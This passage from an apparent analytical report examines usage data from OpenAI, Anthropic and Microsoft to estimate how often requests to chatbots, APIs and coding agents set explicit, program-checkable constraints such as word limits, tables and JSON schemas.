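The move away from work explains only part of the decline in Writing. Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail*, an article on the French data, reports that Writing made up 32.6% of work messages worldwide in September 2026. Work messages are 32.2% of the total, so Writing at work accounts for 10.5% of all messages, about half of Writing's overall share of 21.4%. Writing makes up about 16% of non-work messages.

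If work had kept its July 2024 share of 51.6% of messages, and Writing had been as common in work and non-work messages as it was in September 2026, Writing would have made up 24.6% of all messages. The shift away from work therefore accounts for about 3 of the nearly 13 percentage points that Writing lost. The other 9 or 10 points come from a fall in Writing's share of work messages, non-work messages, or both.

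Paying users resemble the ChatGPT of 2024 more closely. Mikolaj also gives the worldwide share of work messages for each plan in September 2026:

| Plan | Share of messages that are for work |
|---|---|
| Free | 24.7% |
| Go | 42.4% |
| Plus | 50.8% |
| Pro | 68.1% |

Subscribers probably set formats and lengths more often than people on the free plan, because people are much more likely to ask for an output in work messages. People using company accounts, which these figures leave out, may do so even more often.

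Use also varies by occupation. Chatterji and colleagues matched some users to public information about their jobs. Writing made up 52% of work messages from people in management and business. Technical Help made up 37% for people in computer-related jobs, compared with about 8% for most other groups. Asking made up 47% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, compared with 32% for people in non-professional jobs such as clerical and service work.

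### What the work-activity labels add

OpenAI also sorts work messages by activity, using O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. These labels could in principle be more useful for studying constraints, since one of them covers editing documents. Editing documents was the most common activity in France in the third quarter of 2026, at 17.1% of classified work messages, according to Clubic. Graphic design accounted for 6.7%, and programming came ninth at 2.8%.

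Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that making decisions and solving problems ranked first in the US in the first quarter of 2026, at 21.6%. Thinking creatively accounted for 15.6% and documenting information for 11.8%. This ranking can't be compared with the French one, because O*NET has several levels of detail and the American categories are much broader than the French ones.

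The labels are also hard to apply. A manager who asks ChatGPT to tighten a memo about which supplier to choose is both editing a document and making a decision. When two OpenAI staff members labelled the same messages by activity, they agreed less than staff did when labelling by topic (a kappa of 0.37 against 0.47).

Changes within each country are more informative, because the categories stay the same. Editing and revising documents fell from 24.4% of French work messages in early 2025 to 17.1% now, while graphic design's share more than doubled. In the US, requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in the year to early 2026, and work with computers fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) likewise reports that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use but was losing share to more specialized tasks. All of this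 fits the decline of Writing in the topic data. It is harder to say how constraints have changed, because a request for advice can ask for a table, and a request for a poster can specify its exact wording.

### Where the categories hide constraints

OpenAI's labelling prompts include sample requests for each category, and some of these set conditions. The first four requests in the table come from the prompt for labelling topics. The last comes from an invented conversation in the same paper, and the topic listed for it is the most likely fit.

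| Sample request | Topic | Condition, and what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln." | Writing | Three paragraphs: a program |
| "Create a CSV with the top 10 most populated countries..." | Technical Help | CSV format and ten countries: a program |
| "Create a spreadsheet for mortgage payments." | Multimedia | A spreadsheet file: a program |
| "Recommend a good laptop under $1000." | Seeking Information | Price: someone with current prices |
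| "give me 3 cultural activities to do with teens" | Practical Guidance | Three items: a program. Suitable for teenagers: a person or a model |

Each of the five main topics in this table has a request with an explicit condition, and in four of them a program could check at least part of that condition. Most of the constraints are in topics other than Writing.

Oddly, OpenAI's prompt puts the spreadsheet in a category for media "other than text or images", together with slides for a tax law conference, a YouTube video and a podcast about ancient history. Structure matters a great deal in spreadsheets and slides, yet they count towards Multimedia. That topic also includes requests for pictures, such as an astronaut riding a unicorn, which a text-checking program can't check. The rise of Multimedia to 8.8% of messages could therefore mean more structured output or just more pictures. Pictures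 are the likelier explanation for most of the rise, because Multimedia spiked after the release of the image generator.

Data extraction, one of the clearest examples of a task with many constraints, has no category of its own. In the list of topics, a request to extract names and dates into a CSV file could count as data analysis, because the user wants something taken out of the material, or as editing, because the user supplied a text and wants it in another form. Data extraction could therefore be more common than the 0.4% for data analysis.

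Practical Guidance probably includes the most requests with checkable constraints that the topic label doesn't show, because it is the largest topic. Chatterji and colleagues note that advice on recovering from a sports injury is Asking, while a recovery plan that the user could print out is Doing, and both are Practical Guidance. A request for advice might set no constraints, while a request for a plan might specify six weeks, three sessions a week, and a table that fits on one page. A program could check most of those constraints.

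The number of sample requests that set a constraint also depends on how a constraint is defined. The prompt for topics contains 111 sample requests. On a strict definition, only the three-paragraph essay and the CSV file (just under 2% of the requests) set a condition that a short program could check. A looser definition would add the sonnet (which should have 14 lines), the two requests for Python code, the spreadsheet, the slides and the five translations, bringing the total to 12, or about 11%.

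OpenAI chose the requests to make its categories clear, so neither percentage is an estimate for real traffic. In the prompt for Asking, Doing and Expressing, two of the five examples of Doing are requests for a table or a CSV file, and none of the five examples of Asking includes a condition on the form of the answer.

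## What people use Claude for

About a third of conversations with Claude produce a piece of writing, such as a report or an email. Another third produce an explanation or advice, and about a sixth produce code. These figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026, the first in the series to sort conversations by what Claude made. Earlier studies sorted them by subject or by job task. The new labels describe the form of the answer more closely, but they don't record whether the user asked for that form or set any limits on it.

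### Subjects and job tasks

In Clio's sample of a million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at 10.4%. Content creation and communication made up 9.2%, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases*. Tamkin and colleagues put education at more than 7% and business strategy and operations at nearly 6%. The business category included some writing requests, such as drafting professional messages. The sample also contained thousands of small clusters, such as dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

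Anthropic started the Economic Index in February 2025 to study how AI affects work, so it changed its labels for conversations to job tasks. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US database of occupations that OpenAI has also used. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of all use. According to Anthropic's announcement, Clio matches each conversation to a job task, which corresponds to an occupation. A student's question about why a web page keeps crashing therefore counts towards computing occupations.

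Job-task labels, like topics, reveal little about a request's constraints. "Edit documents" fits both "Fix the typos in this report" and "Cut this report to 300 words", but only the second sets a condition that a program can check. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations from November 2025. Even a list that long wouldn't help much, because task descriptions cover what people in an occupation generally do, while a word limit belongs to a particular request.

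By this measure, coding has stayed at just over a third of use. Anthropic (2025) put it at 36% in its September report, and Anthropic (2026) put computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The rest became more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026. Over the same months, personal use rose from 35% to 42% while work use stayed at about 45%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

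According to Anthropic, early users came for specialized tasks such as programming, and later users bring a wider range, including questions about sports scores, product comparisons and home maintenance. Few people set constraints when they ask for a score, so the newer users may be lowering the share of requests that include them.

The Index also labels how people work with Claude. Handa and colleagues found 43% automation, in which Claude does the task with little input from the user, and 57% augmentation, in which the user learns something or works on the result with Claude. These labels don't capture constraints either, although they concern how people give instructions. One of Anthropic's examples of automation is "translate this document", which sets no condition apart from the task. In another, the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The second request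 is a judged constraint, if it is a constraint at all.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which the user hands over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39%. The figures don't show whether these users spell out more conditions in advance, because they don't plan to correct the result, or are happy with whatever they get.

### What Claude produces

For the June 2026 report, a classifier sorted chat and Cowork conversations into more than 30 categories by their main output, which Anthropic calls an artifact. (Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 to carry out longer office tasks, such as building a slide deck.) Artifacts include reports and apps, but also explanations that appear only in the chat window, which is why 93% of conversations produced one.

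The most common artifacts were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Anthropic also gives rough totals for broader groups. The "other" row below is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, so it is approximate.

| Main output | Share of conversations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational output | About a third | Explanations, guidance |
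| Written deliverable | About a third | Documents, presentations |
| Code and technical work | About a sixth | Apps, scripts |
| Other | About a tenth | |
| No artifact | 7% | |

Explanations and guidance account for 28 of the roughly 33 percentage points in the first row. Written deliverables are more spread out, since documents and reports make up less than half of them.

An output label is a better guide to constraints than a job task, because people are more likely to have a length or a template in mind for a report than for an explanation. But the label describes what Claude produced, and Claude may have chosen the form. Someone who asks what to know before renting a flat in Berlin might get a report with headings and a checklist, and the conversation could then count as a document although the user set no constraints. Conversely, "Explain inflation in two sentences, for a ten-year-old"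 produces an explanation but sets two constraints, a length that can be verified and a reading level that has to be judged.

Some outputs have to follow rules that the user doesn't state. A database query must follow the grammar of its language, and a program can check that it runs. Similarly, a sonnet has 14 lines. An explicit constraint, as defined here, is one the user states, so a request for a sonnet or for "a query that finds last month's orders" doesn't count unless the user adds a constraint, such as the names of the columns the query should return.

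The classifier gives each conversation one label, however long it is. The median conversation that produced a blog post or an article had 13 exchanges. Anthropic's data counts this as one conversation with one output, while OpenAI Signals would count a similar chat 13 times as much as a single question. The two companies' figures for the share of written work are therefore hard to compare, even where the categories have similar names.

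Anthropic's data also give some indication of how often users supply their own text. A classifier estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and answer. On average, Claude's answers required about one more year than the prompts, and 1.7 more years when the user wanted an app or a website. The gap was only 0.3 years for emails and almost zero for blog posts and academic papers. Anthropic suggests that these prompts contain drafts or source material in the same style as the finished text. If that is right, much of the writing done with Claude is revision, as it is with ChatGPT. The evidence is thin, however, because people who write academic papers may simply write difficult prompts.

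### Extraction, formatting and other narrow labels

Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorted 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 into 20 kinds of work. Business process and operations was the largest, at 33.4%, followed by content creation and copywriting at 16.4%. Document processing and extraction made up 4.1%. OpenAI's list of topics has no separate category for data extraction.

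The true share of extraction in Cowork is probably higher than 4.1%, because the business category includes reconciling spreadsheets and combining scattered updates into one report. Both usually involve copying particular facts from one file into a set place in another. But Cowork's users aren't typical of Claude's. The sample covers organizations, and personal uses made up only about 5% of sessions.

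The same study shows how much a category's share can depend on the labelling. Anthropic started its sample on May 11 because category sizes had shifted around that date. The shift seemed to come from a change in its labelling system rather than in what people were doing, but an outsider comparing April with June might have mistaken it for a trend.

Anthropic also groups requests by subject and publishes the results by country. *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El Observador, lists the ten largest groups in Uruguay in the June data. Schoolwork was the largest, with 7.7% of conversations. Promotional writing made up 4.5%, a group called "formatted writing" made up 1.9%, and slide decks made up 1.8%.

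That label comes about as close as any in the large studies to describing a constraint, but 1.9% isn't a rate of format constraints, even for Uruguay. The label could cover documents that need headings and tables as well as texts that must follow a template. A promotional text with a character limit would presumably count as promotional writing, and a slide deck with a set number of slides as a slide deck. The ten groups together make up only 31% of Uruguayan use, so most requests with a required format could fall outside them.

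As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic hadn't updated the Index's public dashboard since June 26, so the June report is still the latest general account of Claude use. A newer study, released on November 5, covers only research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions, and data analysis made up 33.7% of those with Claude. In OpenAI's 2025 study of all ChatGPT use, data analysis was 0.4% of messages. Most of that difference must come from the samples, since one study covers researchers at work and the other covers all users.

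### Work, coursework and personal use

People produce quite different things with Claude for different purposes. The table lists the most common outputs for each purpose in the June 2026 data, where Anthropic reports them.

| Output | Work | Coursework | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Explanations | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Recommendations | | | 22% |
| Educational materials | | 11% | |
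| Email drafts | 7% | | |
| Analyses and summaries | 6% | | |
| Academic papers | | 6% | |

The 22% for recommendations and the 11% of all conversations that produced guidance are almost certainly the same category under different names, so an estimate of how much of Claude's use is advice should count them only once. Personal use was around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or about 39% over a week if every day counts equally. More than 80% of guidance conversations were personal, which comes to about 9% of all conversations (0.8 × 11) and about 23% of personal ones (9 / 39). If recommendations were a separate category, Anthropic would have had to list guidance beside it as equally common.

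Documents come mostly from work and study. Personal conversations are 39% of the total and 6% of them produce documents, so personal documents account for a little over 2% of all conversations. Documents of every kind account for 15%. About one document in six is therefore personal, compared with well over half of explanations. Employers and teachers often set the length or layout of what people hand in, and a user may pass these rules on to Claude or paste in the whole assignment. This is a reason to expect more explicit constraints in work and coursework than in personal chats, although Anthropic didn't measure them.

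Purpose can also matter within a single type of output. Of the plans and strategies, 44% are for work and 49% are personal. The personal ones are mostly plans such as travel itineraries and workout schedules, where the user has a number of days to fill, and the work ones tend to be business or content strategies. Creative writing is overwhelmingly personal and consists largely of fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry. The 13% written for work is mostly short-video scripts, screenplays and speeches. Length limits matter more for a 30-second video script than for a fan-fiction chapter, which can usually be as long as its author likes.

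Marketing content, blog posts and database queries are each at least 80% work-related, and they become less common when offices close. At weekends, conversations shift from business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A count of constraints based only on Saturday's conversations would therefore probably be too low.

Anthropic's earlier Index reports used seven-day samples, which include a weekend but can still fall in an unusual week. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The June report avoids most of this problem because Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

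### How much the request leaves open

Anthropic also scored how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude produced the scores by answering specific questions about anonymized transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it introduced the measure in January.

In the June data, calculations, translations and answers to questions had the lowest autonomy scores, and apps and websites, games, and presentations were among the highest. Anthropic's explanation is that the original text largely determines a translation, while someone building a website has to choose among many possibilities. The score is therefore indirect evidence of how far a request determines the answer. Low-scoring requests often have one correct result or a narrow range of good ones, but two excellent responses to the same high-scoring request may have almost nothing in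 common.

It is tempting to read low autonomy as a sign of many constraints, but arithmetic or a source text can fix an answer without the user stating any condition. A user can also set several conditions and still leave nearly everything open. Some invented requests show the four combinations:

| Request | Likely autonomy | Stated condition a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| "What is 17% of 2,340?" | Low | None |
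| "Translate this notice into Polish, in at most 50 words" | Low | Length |
| "Build a website for my bakery" | High | None |
| "Make ten slides on our sales, with at most 20 words on each" | High | Number of slides, words per slide |

The slides request has the most constraints of the four, but Claude still has to decide which sales figures matter, how to order them, what to chart and what the audience should conclude.

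The length of the output probably affects the autonomy scores too, because a bigger job contains more decisions, whatever the user has specified. Across the types of output, average autonomy rises with the amount of text that Claude processes and generates (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). In work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as much.

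Autonomy also depends on how closely the user supervises. People write blog posts and articles in chat and Cowork, but also with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic says the requests are similar in both places, but the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, compared with the 13 rounds in chat and Cowork. Claude has more autonomy when nobody steps in, so similar requests can get different autonomy scores, and the score isn't a measure of what the requests say.

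Autonomy and constraints are probably connected within one type of output. A request for a blog post with an outline, a length and a list of points to cover leaves less to decide than a request for "a blog post about bees", and a user who directs 13 rounds of revision is likely to add conditions. To test this, Anthropic would have to compare the scores of blog posts with and without stated conditions. Its published averages compare blog posts with games and translations, and those differences mostly reflect the type of output.

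### Why Claude's users seem to code so much more

The figures for the two chatbots differ most on coding. OpenAI's 2025 study put programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while about a third of Claude conversations in early 2025 involved coding. When both companies published new usage reports within days of each other in September 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted ChatGPT's personal uses with Claude's heavy use for coding, education and research. The eightfold difference in coding exaggerates the contrast, because the two figures measure different things.

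The Claude figure comes from a sample that Anthropic had limited to conversations that might involve a job task, which removed much of the small talk and personal use that ChatGPT's total includes. About a third of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study were for work, so even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have made up about 13% of work messages (4.2 / 0.33). Claude's share would then be about two and a half times as large. The actual difference is larger, because plenty of people program for fun or for school, and because a personal request can resemble a job task and stay in Anthropic's sample.

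The labels also differ, because Anthropic's figures count tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which cover more than programming. A closer match in OpenAI's data is Technical Help, which includes maths and data analysis as well as programming and came to 7.6%. Sorting by output instead of task also lowers Claude's figure. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, but code and technical work made up only about a sixth of chat and Cowork outputs a few months later. One likely reason is that some programmers had moved to other Anthropic products by then. Another is that someone who asks what an error message means is doing a computing task but gets an explanation rather than code.

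The 2025 study took only one message from each ChatGPT conversation, so the difference in units matters less than it might seem. It could still shift the result a little, for example if the message taken from a coding chat was "thanks".

Most of the remaining difference comes from who uses each chatbot. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in spring 2026, about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it overstates the share of specialists, but hardly by enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

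Tamkin and colleagues provide better evidence by also running Clio on two public datasets, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million chats with various models. Coding made up between 15% and 25% of conversations in each dataset, including Claude's. So the ChatGPT users in WildChat, who came through a research project in 2023 and 2024, were coding about as much as Claude users. They were probably more technical than the average ChatGPT user today. OpenAI's own figures support this, since Technical Help fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026.

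In the best current comparison, code and technical work makes up one-sixth of Claude use and 4.6% of ChatGPT use. Claude's share is nearly four times as large, but the two figures count different units, and Claude's includes Cowork.

Because coding makes up a larger share of requests to Claude than to ChatGPT, comparisons of how often users set checkable constraints depend on whether requests for code count. A request for a Python script sets no word limit, but a program can check whether the answer is valid Python and, with suitable tests, whether it works. Counting every request for code as having a checkable constraint would raise Claude's rate by up to about 17 percentage points and, on the 2025 figure for programming, ChatGPT's by up to about 4. Estimates for the two chatbots could then differ by more than ten points even if their users set word limits and table formats equally often.

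## Requests from software, coding agents and company accounts

The figures for ChatGPT and Claude so far come mostly from people typing into a chat window. A company's software can also send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. Often nobody reads the answer before the next program acts on it. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, send a model many requests to carry out one instruction from a person. Employees also use chatbots through company accounts, which OpenAI's data on individual users leave out.

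Strict formats are probably much more common in requests from software than in chats. A person who asks for a table and gets a list can still read the list, but a program that can't find a field called "total" may stop or pass an empty value to the next step. If 1% of answers break the format and failures are independent, the chance that all 50 answers in a 50-answer job are usable is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A program can retry after a bad answer, but developers still have a strong reason to specify the format exactly and check it every time.

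### An invoice with a valid but wrong amount

Suppose a wholesaler's accounting program sends each supplier's invoice to a model and puts the answer straight into the payment system. The developer attaches a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields the answer must contain and the kind of value each can hold. One invoice charges €1,000 for paper and €200 in tax, subtracts a €300 deposit that the wholesaler has already paid, and asks for the remaining €900. The model returns these values:

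| Field | Rule in the schema | Model's answer | Fits the schema? |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | Text | Novak Paper | Yes |
| invoice_date | Year-month-day | 2026-11-03 | Yes |
| currency | EUR, USD or GBP | EUR | Yes |
| net | A number, zero or more | 1000 | Yes |
| tax | A number, zero or more | 200 | Yes |
| amount_due | A number, zero or more | 1200 | Yes |

The program first checks that the answer is valid JSON, so a missing bracket or a friendly opening sentence would make it fail. It then checks that all six fields are there and that each value follows its rule. "Twelve hundred" would fail as a number, and "euros" would fail as a currency. The developer has also added a test beyond the schema to check that the net amount and the tax add up to the amount due, which they do here (1,000 + 200 = 1,200).

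The wholesaler then pays €300 too much because the model ignored the deposit. No schema of this kind can catch the mistake, since 900 and 1,200 are equally valid numbers, and the developer's extra test would even have rejected the correct answer. A comparison with the wholesaler's payment records would catch it, but only if the developer had thought of deposits. As with the ice-rink question in IFEval, an answer can meet every condition the program checks and still be wrong.

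Software can also enforce a schema while the model is writing. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and picks each one from a list of candidates. The software removes any candidate that would break the schema, so the currency field can only contain EUR, USD or GBP. Nearly every completed answer then fits the schema, even if the model is bad at following instructions. Schemas could therefore be very common in API traffic without a model's own skill with formats mattering much, though the model would still have to put the right amount in the field.

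### Constraints that users don't type

Developers usually write their conditions once, either in a system prompt (standing instructions that the software sends with every request) or in a schema setting outside the text. In the wholesaler's case, the only new text in each request is the invoice, which contains no constraints on the answer.

The same thing happens when a person is typing. A customer might ask a shop's chatbot "Where's my parcel?" while the shop's standing instructions require it to answer in under 60 words and make no promises about refunds. A count based only on what customers type would miss both constraints, even though a program can check at least the length.

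Reusable instructions are also part of ordinary office work now. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranked companies that use OpenAI's products by the number of tokens produced per active user. In the top 10% of companies, 19% of weekly users used skills, which store instructions for a recurring task, compared with 3% in the middle 10%. An employee who types "do the weekly sales report" may trigger a skill that sets the report's headings and length.

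Developers also have a financial reason to leave out conditions that don't matter. API customers pay for the text they send as well as the text they receive, and Anthropic counts system prompts and attached files as input. An unnecessary sentence in the system prompt can therefore cost money on every call, while a chat user can add "in about 100 words" without thinking. The conditions developers keep probably tend to be ones that would cause trouble if violated.

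In chats, explicit constraints are the ones the user states, and it's debatable whether a developer's conditions also count. In API traffic the developer is arguably the user, but if the developer builds a chatbot for a shop, the shop's customer is a user too. Reporting two rates would avoid the problem, one for constraints in what people type and one for constraints in everything the model receives.

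None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft usage reports discussed here gives either rate for business traffic, or the share of API calls that use structured output. Providers could count calls with a schema setting without reading any content, because their systems have to process the setting. Conditions written into a system prompt would be harder to count, since a classifier would have to recognise them.

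### The task mix in API traffic

Anthropic's reports give the most detail on what API customers do. Its Economic Index has covered them since September 2025, starting with a million records from that August. Anthropic sampled these at random from customers whose requests made up roughly half of its direct API traffic. Each record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so a job that takes 40 calls counts, on average, 40 times as much as a job that takes one.

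The table compares API traffic with Claude.ai chats by the occupations the tasks belong to. The November figures come from the report Anthropic released in January 2026.

| Type of task | Claude.ai, August 2025 | API, August 2025 | API, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 44% | 46% |
| Office and administrative | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Education and library | 12% | 4% | |
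| Arts, design and media | 8% | 5% | |

Office and administrative tasks are the most interesting group for structured output. Anthropic attributes their growth to businesses automating routine work such as managing emails, processing documents, updating customer records and scheduling. Much of this work involves turning loose text into fixed fields, such as a name, a category or an appointment time. In the August data, the average output for these tasks was 17% shorter than the average across all tasks, while for education tasks it was 25% longer. The short outputs are consistent with Claude filling in records, but also with it writing brief emails.

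Anthropic also grouped the August records with Clio, and two of the largest groups mention data extraction. Building and fixing systems for data extraction and analytics made up 4.4% of API traffic, and building tools to extract and convert data made up 2.9%. In both groups Claude helps to write the software that does the extracting, so it returns code rather than a completed record, and the combined 7.3% is not the share of data extraction itself. Processing and evaluating business and recruitment data, at 1.9%, is closer to the wholesaler's use. Another 4.7% was marketing, business and journalistic writing, where length limits and templates are plausible but a schema is less likely.

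In 77% of the API records, the customer handed over a task with little or no back-and-forth, while chats on Claude.ai were split almost evenly between this and more collaborative use. Anthropic explains that API output goes directly to end users or to other software. The 77% therefore can't be used to estimate how much output is structured, since a shop's chatbot can be fully automated and still answer in ordinary sentences.

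API traffic is becoming more repetitive, which may favour strict formats, because a developer who runs the same job many times has more reason to write a schema than someone who asks a question once. The ten most common tasks rose from 28% of records in August 2025 to 32% in November, and The Decoder reports 33% for Anthropic's traffic from February 5 to 12, 2026. But much of the repetition is in coding, since the most common API task in November was correcting errors in software, which made up one record in ten.

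People also type some of the requests that reach the API. The Decoder reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code makes up a growing share. A higher share of computing tasks in the API data can therefore reflect programmers switching tools rather than companies automating new work.

### Coding agents

A programmer might type "Fix the login bug" and leave the rest to an agent. The agent sends the model this request along with a list of available tools, such as opening a file or running a command. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies the details it needs. The agent's software carries out the action, then sends back the result and requests the next step. If the task takes 40 calls to the model, almost all of them require a reply in a fixed format that a program can check. The share of requests with a checkable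 constraint is therefore close to 100% when counting model calls but zero when counting human messages, because the programmer's only message set no such constraint.

A software project may also set conditions through a file of standing rules for agents, such as running the tests before finishing or never editing a certain folder. Programs can check whether an agent followed these rules, even though neither rule concerns the form of a written answer.

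Codex already produces most of the text that OpenAI's enterprise customers generate with Codex and ChatGPT, at 64% of output tokens in June 2026. But OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) points out that agents carry out longer tasks and write more for each one. If one message to an agent led to 20 times as much text as one message to ChatGPT, agents would account for only about 8% of messages. (The factor of 20 is invented, but it shows how little a share of tokens reveals about a share of requests.)

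*Enterprise signals* also sorts a sample of more than 10 million enterprise messages by task. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and a category called "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Teams outside engineering also made many technical requests. Coding made up almost 60% of agentic messages in design teams, and system or agent operations made up 32% of messages in recruiting and 26% in sales.

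Agents are also spreading to work that is harder to check. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of people in legal jobs who used Codex each week through an enterprise account grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold for engineers, though the legal group presumably started much smaller. OpenAI says coding moved to agents first partly because tests make code easier to verify, while other office tasks are often hard to specify and have no clear standard for a good result. If that is right, judged constraints may become more common in requests to agents, even as the agents' tool calls stay strictly formatted.

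In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found an average gap of 0.37 points on its autonomy scale between Claude Code and its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Someone who delegates a whole job in one message has no later round of revisions in which to add a length limit, so any limit has to be in that message or in the standing rules.

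### Company accounts for ChatGPT

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies manage for their staff. Its task data cover 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations, each measured about six months after it adopted the product. A classifier put every message into one of 60 task categories. The sample excludes API traffic and employees' personal accounts.

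In an average week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. These two categories and drafting messages also made up large shares of all messages. Many employees did legal, financial and research tasks, but these produced relatively few messages. Industries differed more in which tasks people tried at least once than in which tasks took up most of their messages. For example, financial and tax work was much more widespread in finance and insurance than in other industries.

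This adds the user as a third unit of counting, alongside messages and conversations, and the choice of unit could greatly affect how common constraints appear. Suppose an employee sends 35 messages a week and 2% of such messages ask for a table. The chance of the employee asking for at least one table that week is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. Half the staff could therefore ask for a format each week even if it appears in few messages.

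### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's data come from Copilot Chat, the chatbot in its Microsoft 365 office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts from February 16 to 22, 2026, one chosen at random from each conversation. An estimated 82% to 89% of use was for work, so these data reflect office use better than data from individual ChatGPT accounts do.

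| Kind of prompt | Share of Copilot Chat prompts |
|---|---|
| Information inquiry and content refinement together | Almost 60% |
| Editing text (part of content refinement) | Almost a quarter |
| General information questions (part of information inquiry) | About 10% |
| Data analysis, including in Excel | 1.5% |
| Informal chat and entertainment | Just over 2% |

Editing text is more than twice as common here as in the 2025 study of individual ChatGPT accounts, where editing and critiquing made up 10.6% of messages. The categories don't match exactly, but small differences in definition can't explain a gap this large. The gap supports the guess that leaving out company accounts makes constraint-heavy tasks look rarer than they are, although not every editing request sets a constraint.

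The share of data analysis is surprisingly low for office software. The study covers only the chat window, not the Copilot features that work directly on a document, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook. Some spreadsheet work probably happens through those features. Microsoft also left out educational institutions and data that have to stay within the EU, so the sample doesn't cover all of Copilot Chat either.

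Editing also made up a growing share of prompts at Microsoft, while Writing's share was shrinking on ChatGPT. In a separate sample of 5.3 million prompts from June 1 to September 22, 2025, content refinement rose from just under 22% of prompts to 28.5%, and information inquiry fell from 38% to 33%. Counts and colleagues see this as a shift away from using chat as a search engine. Four months is a short period, but the change is large enough to make it risky to apply the ChatGPT trend to company users.

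Content refinement made up 38% of prompts from people in real estate and property management but only 17% from people in software development and IT. Programming made up 20% of the software and IT group's prompts. The share of a company's requests that set checkable constraints could therefore depend heavily on its employees' occupations.

Counts and colleagues also labelled work activities in another 105,000 conversations, this time allowing several labels for each. They found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation in what the user wanted, so keeping only one label would lose about 40% of them (0.68 / 1.68). That probably overestimates how many separate requests would be missed, because one request can match two similar activities. Still, it gives some idea of how much other studies may miss by using single labels.

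### Why the rates can't be combined

A constraint rate for all use of language models would have to weight chats and API calls by number, but the public figures for APIs are mostly in tokens. Developments Today's *OpenAI pitches a new phase for business AI* reports that OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute in spring 2026, or about 21.6 trillion a day. That would be 21.6 billion calls a day if the average call used 1,000 tokens, or 432 million if it used 50,000, which is plausible for an agent reading a large codebase. ChatGPT's individual users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the number of API calls could be from a sixth of that to eight times as many.

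Growth in tokens doesn't narrow the range of possible weights for chat and API requests. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the average organization's use of reasoning tokens through the API grew 320-fold in a year. Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes to work out an answer before giving it, so their number can rise steeply when customers switch to models that reason for longer, even if the number of requests stays the same. Because the range of weights is so wide, a combined rate could be close to either the chat rate or the API rate, depending on an assumption that nobody outside the companies can check.

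## How often real prompts state explicit constraints

The few studies of real prompts suggest that about 13% to 30% of requests to chatbots set an explicit constraint. The range is wide partly because the best-known study is unclear about what its percentage is a share of. None of them separately counts requests with a verifiable constraint. Their lists show that most constraints concern content, such as a point the answer should include, and that a program could check only a minority. The prompts come from public collections, many from 2023, and the people who wrote them weren't typical users.

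### Where the 30% comes from

Ferraz and colleagues made their 30% estimate while building RealInstruct, a set of real prompts for testing models. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers deleted ChatGPT's answers and removed conversations that weren't in English. They also removed conversations that a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, flagged as containing a request about code. They kept only the first message of each remaining conversation and used the same model to classify whether it contained constraints. They then checked a subset themselves.

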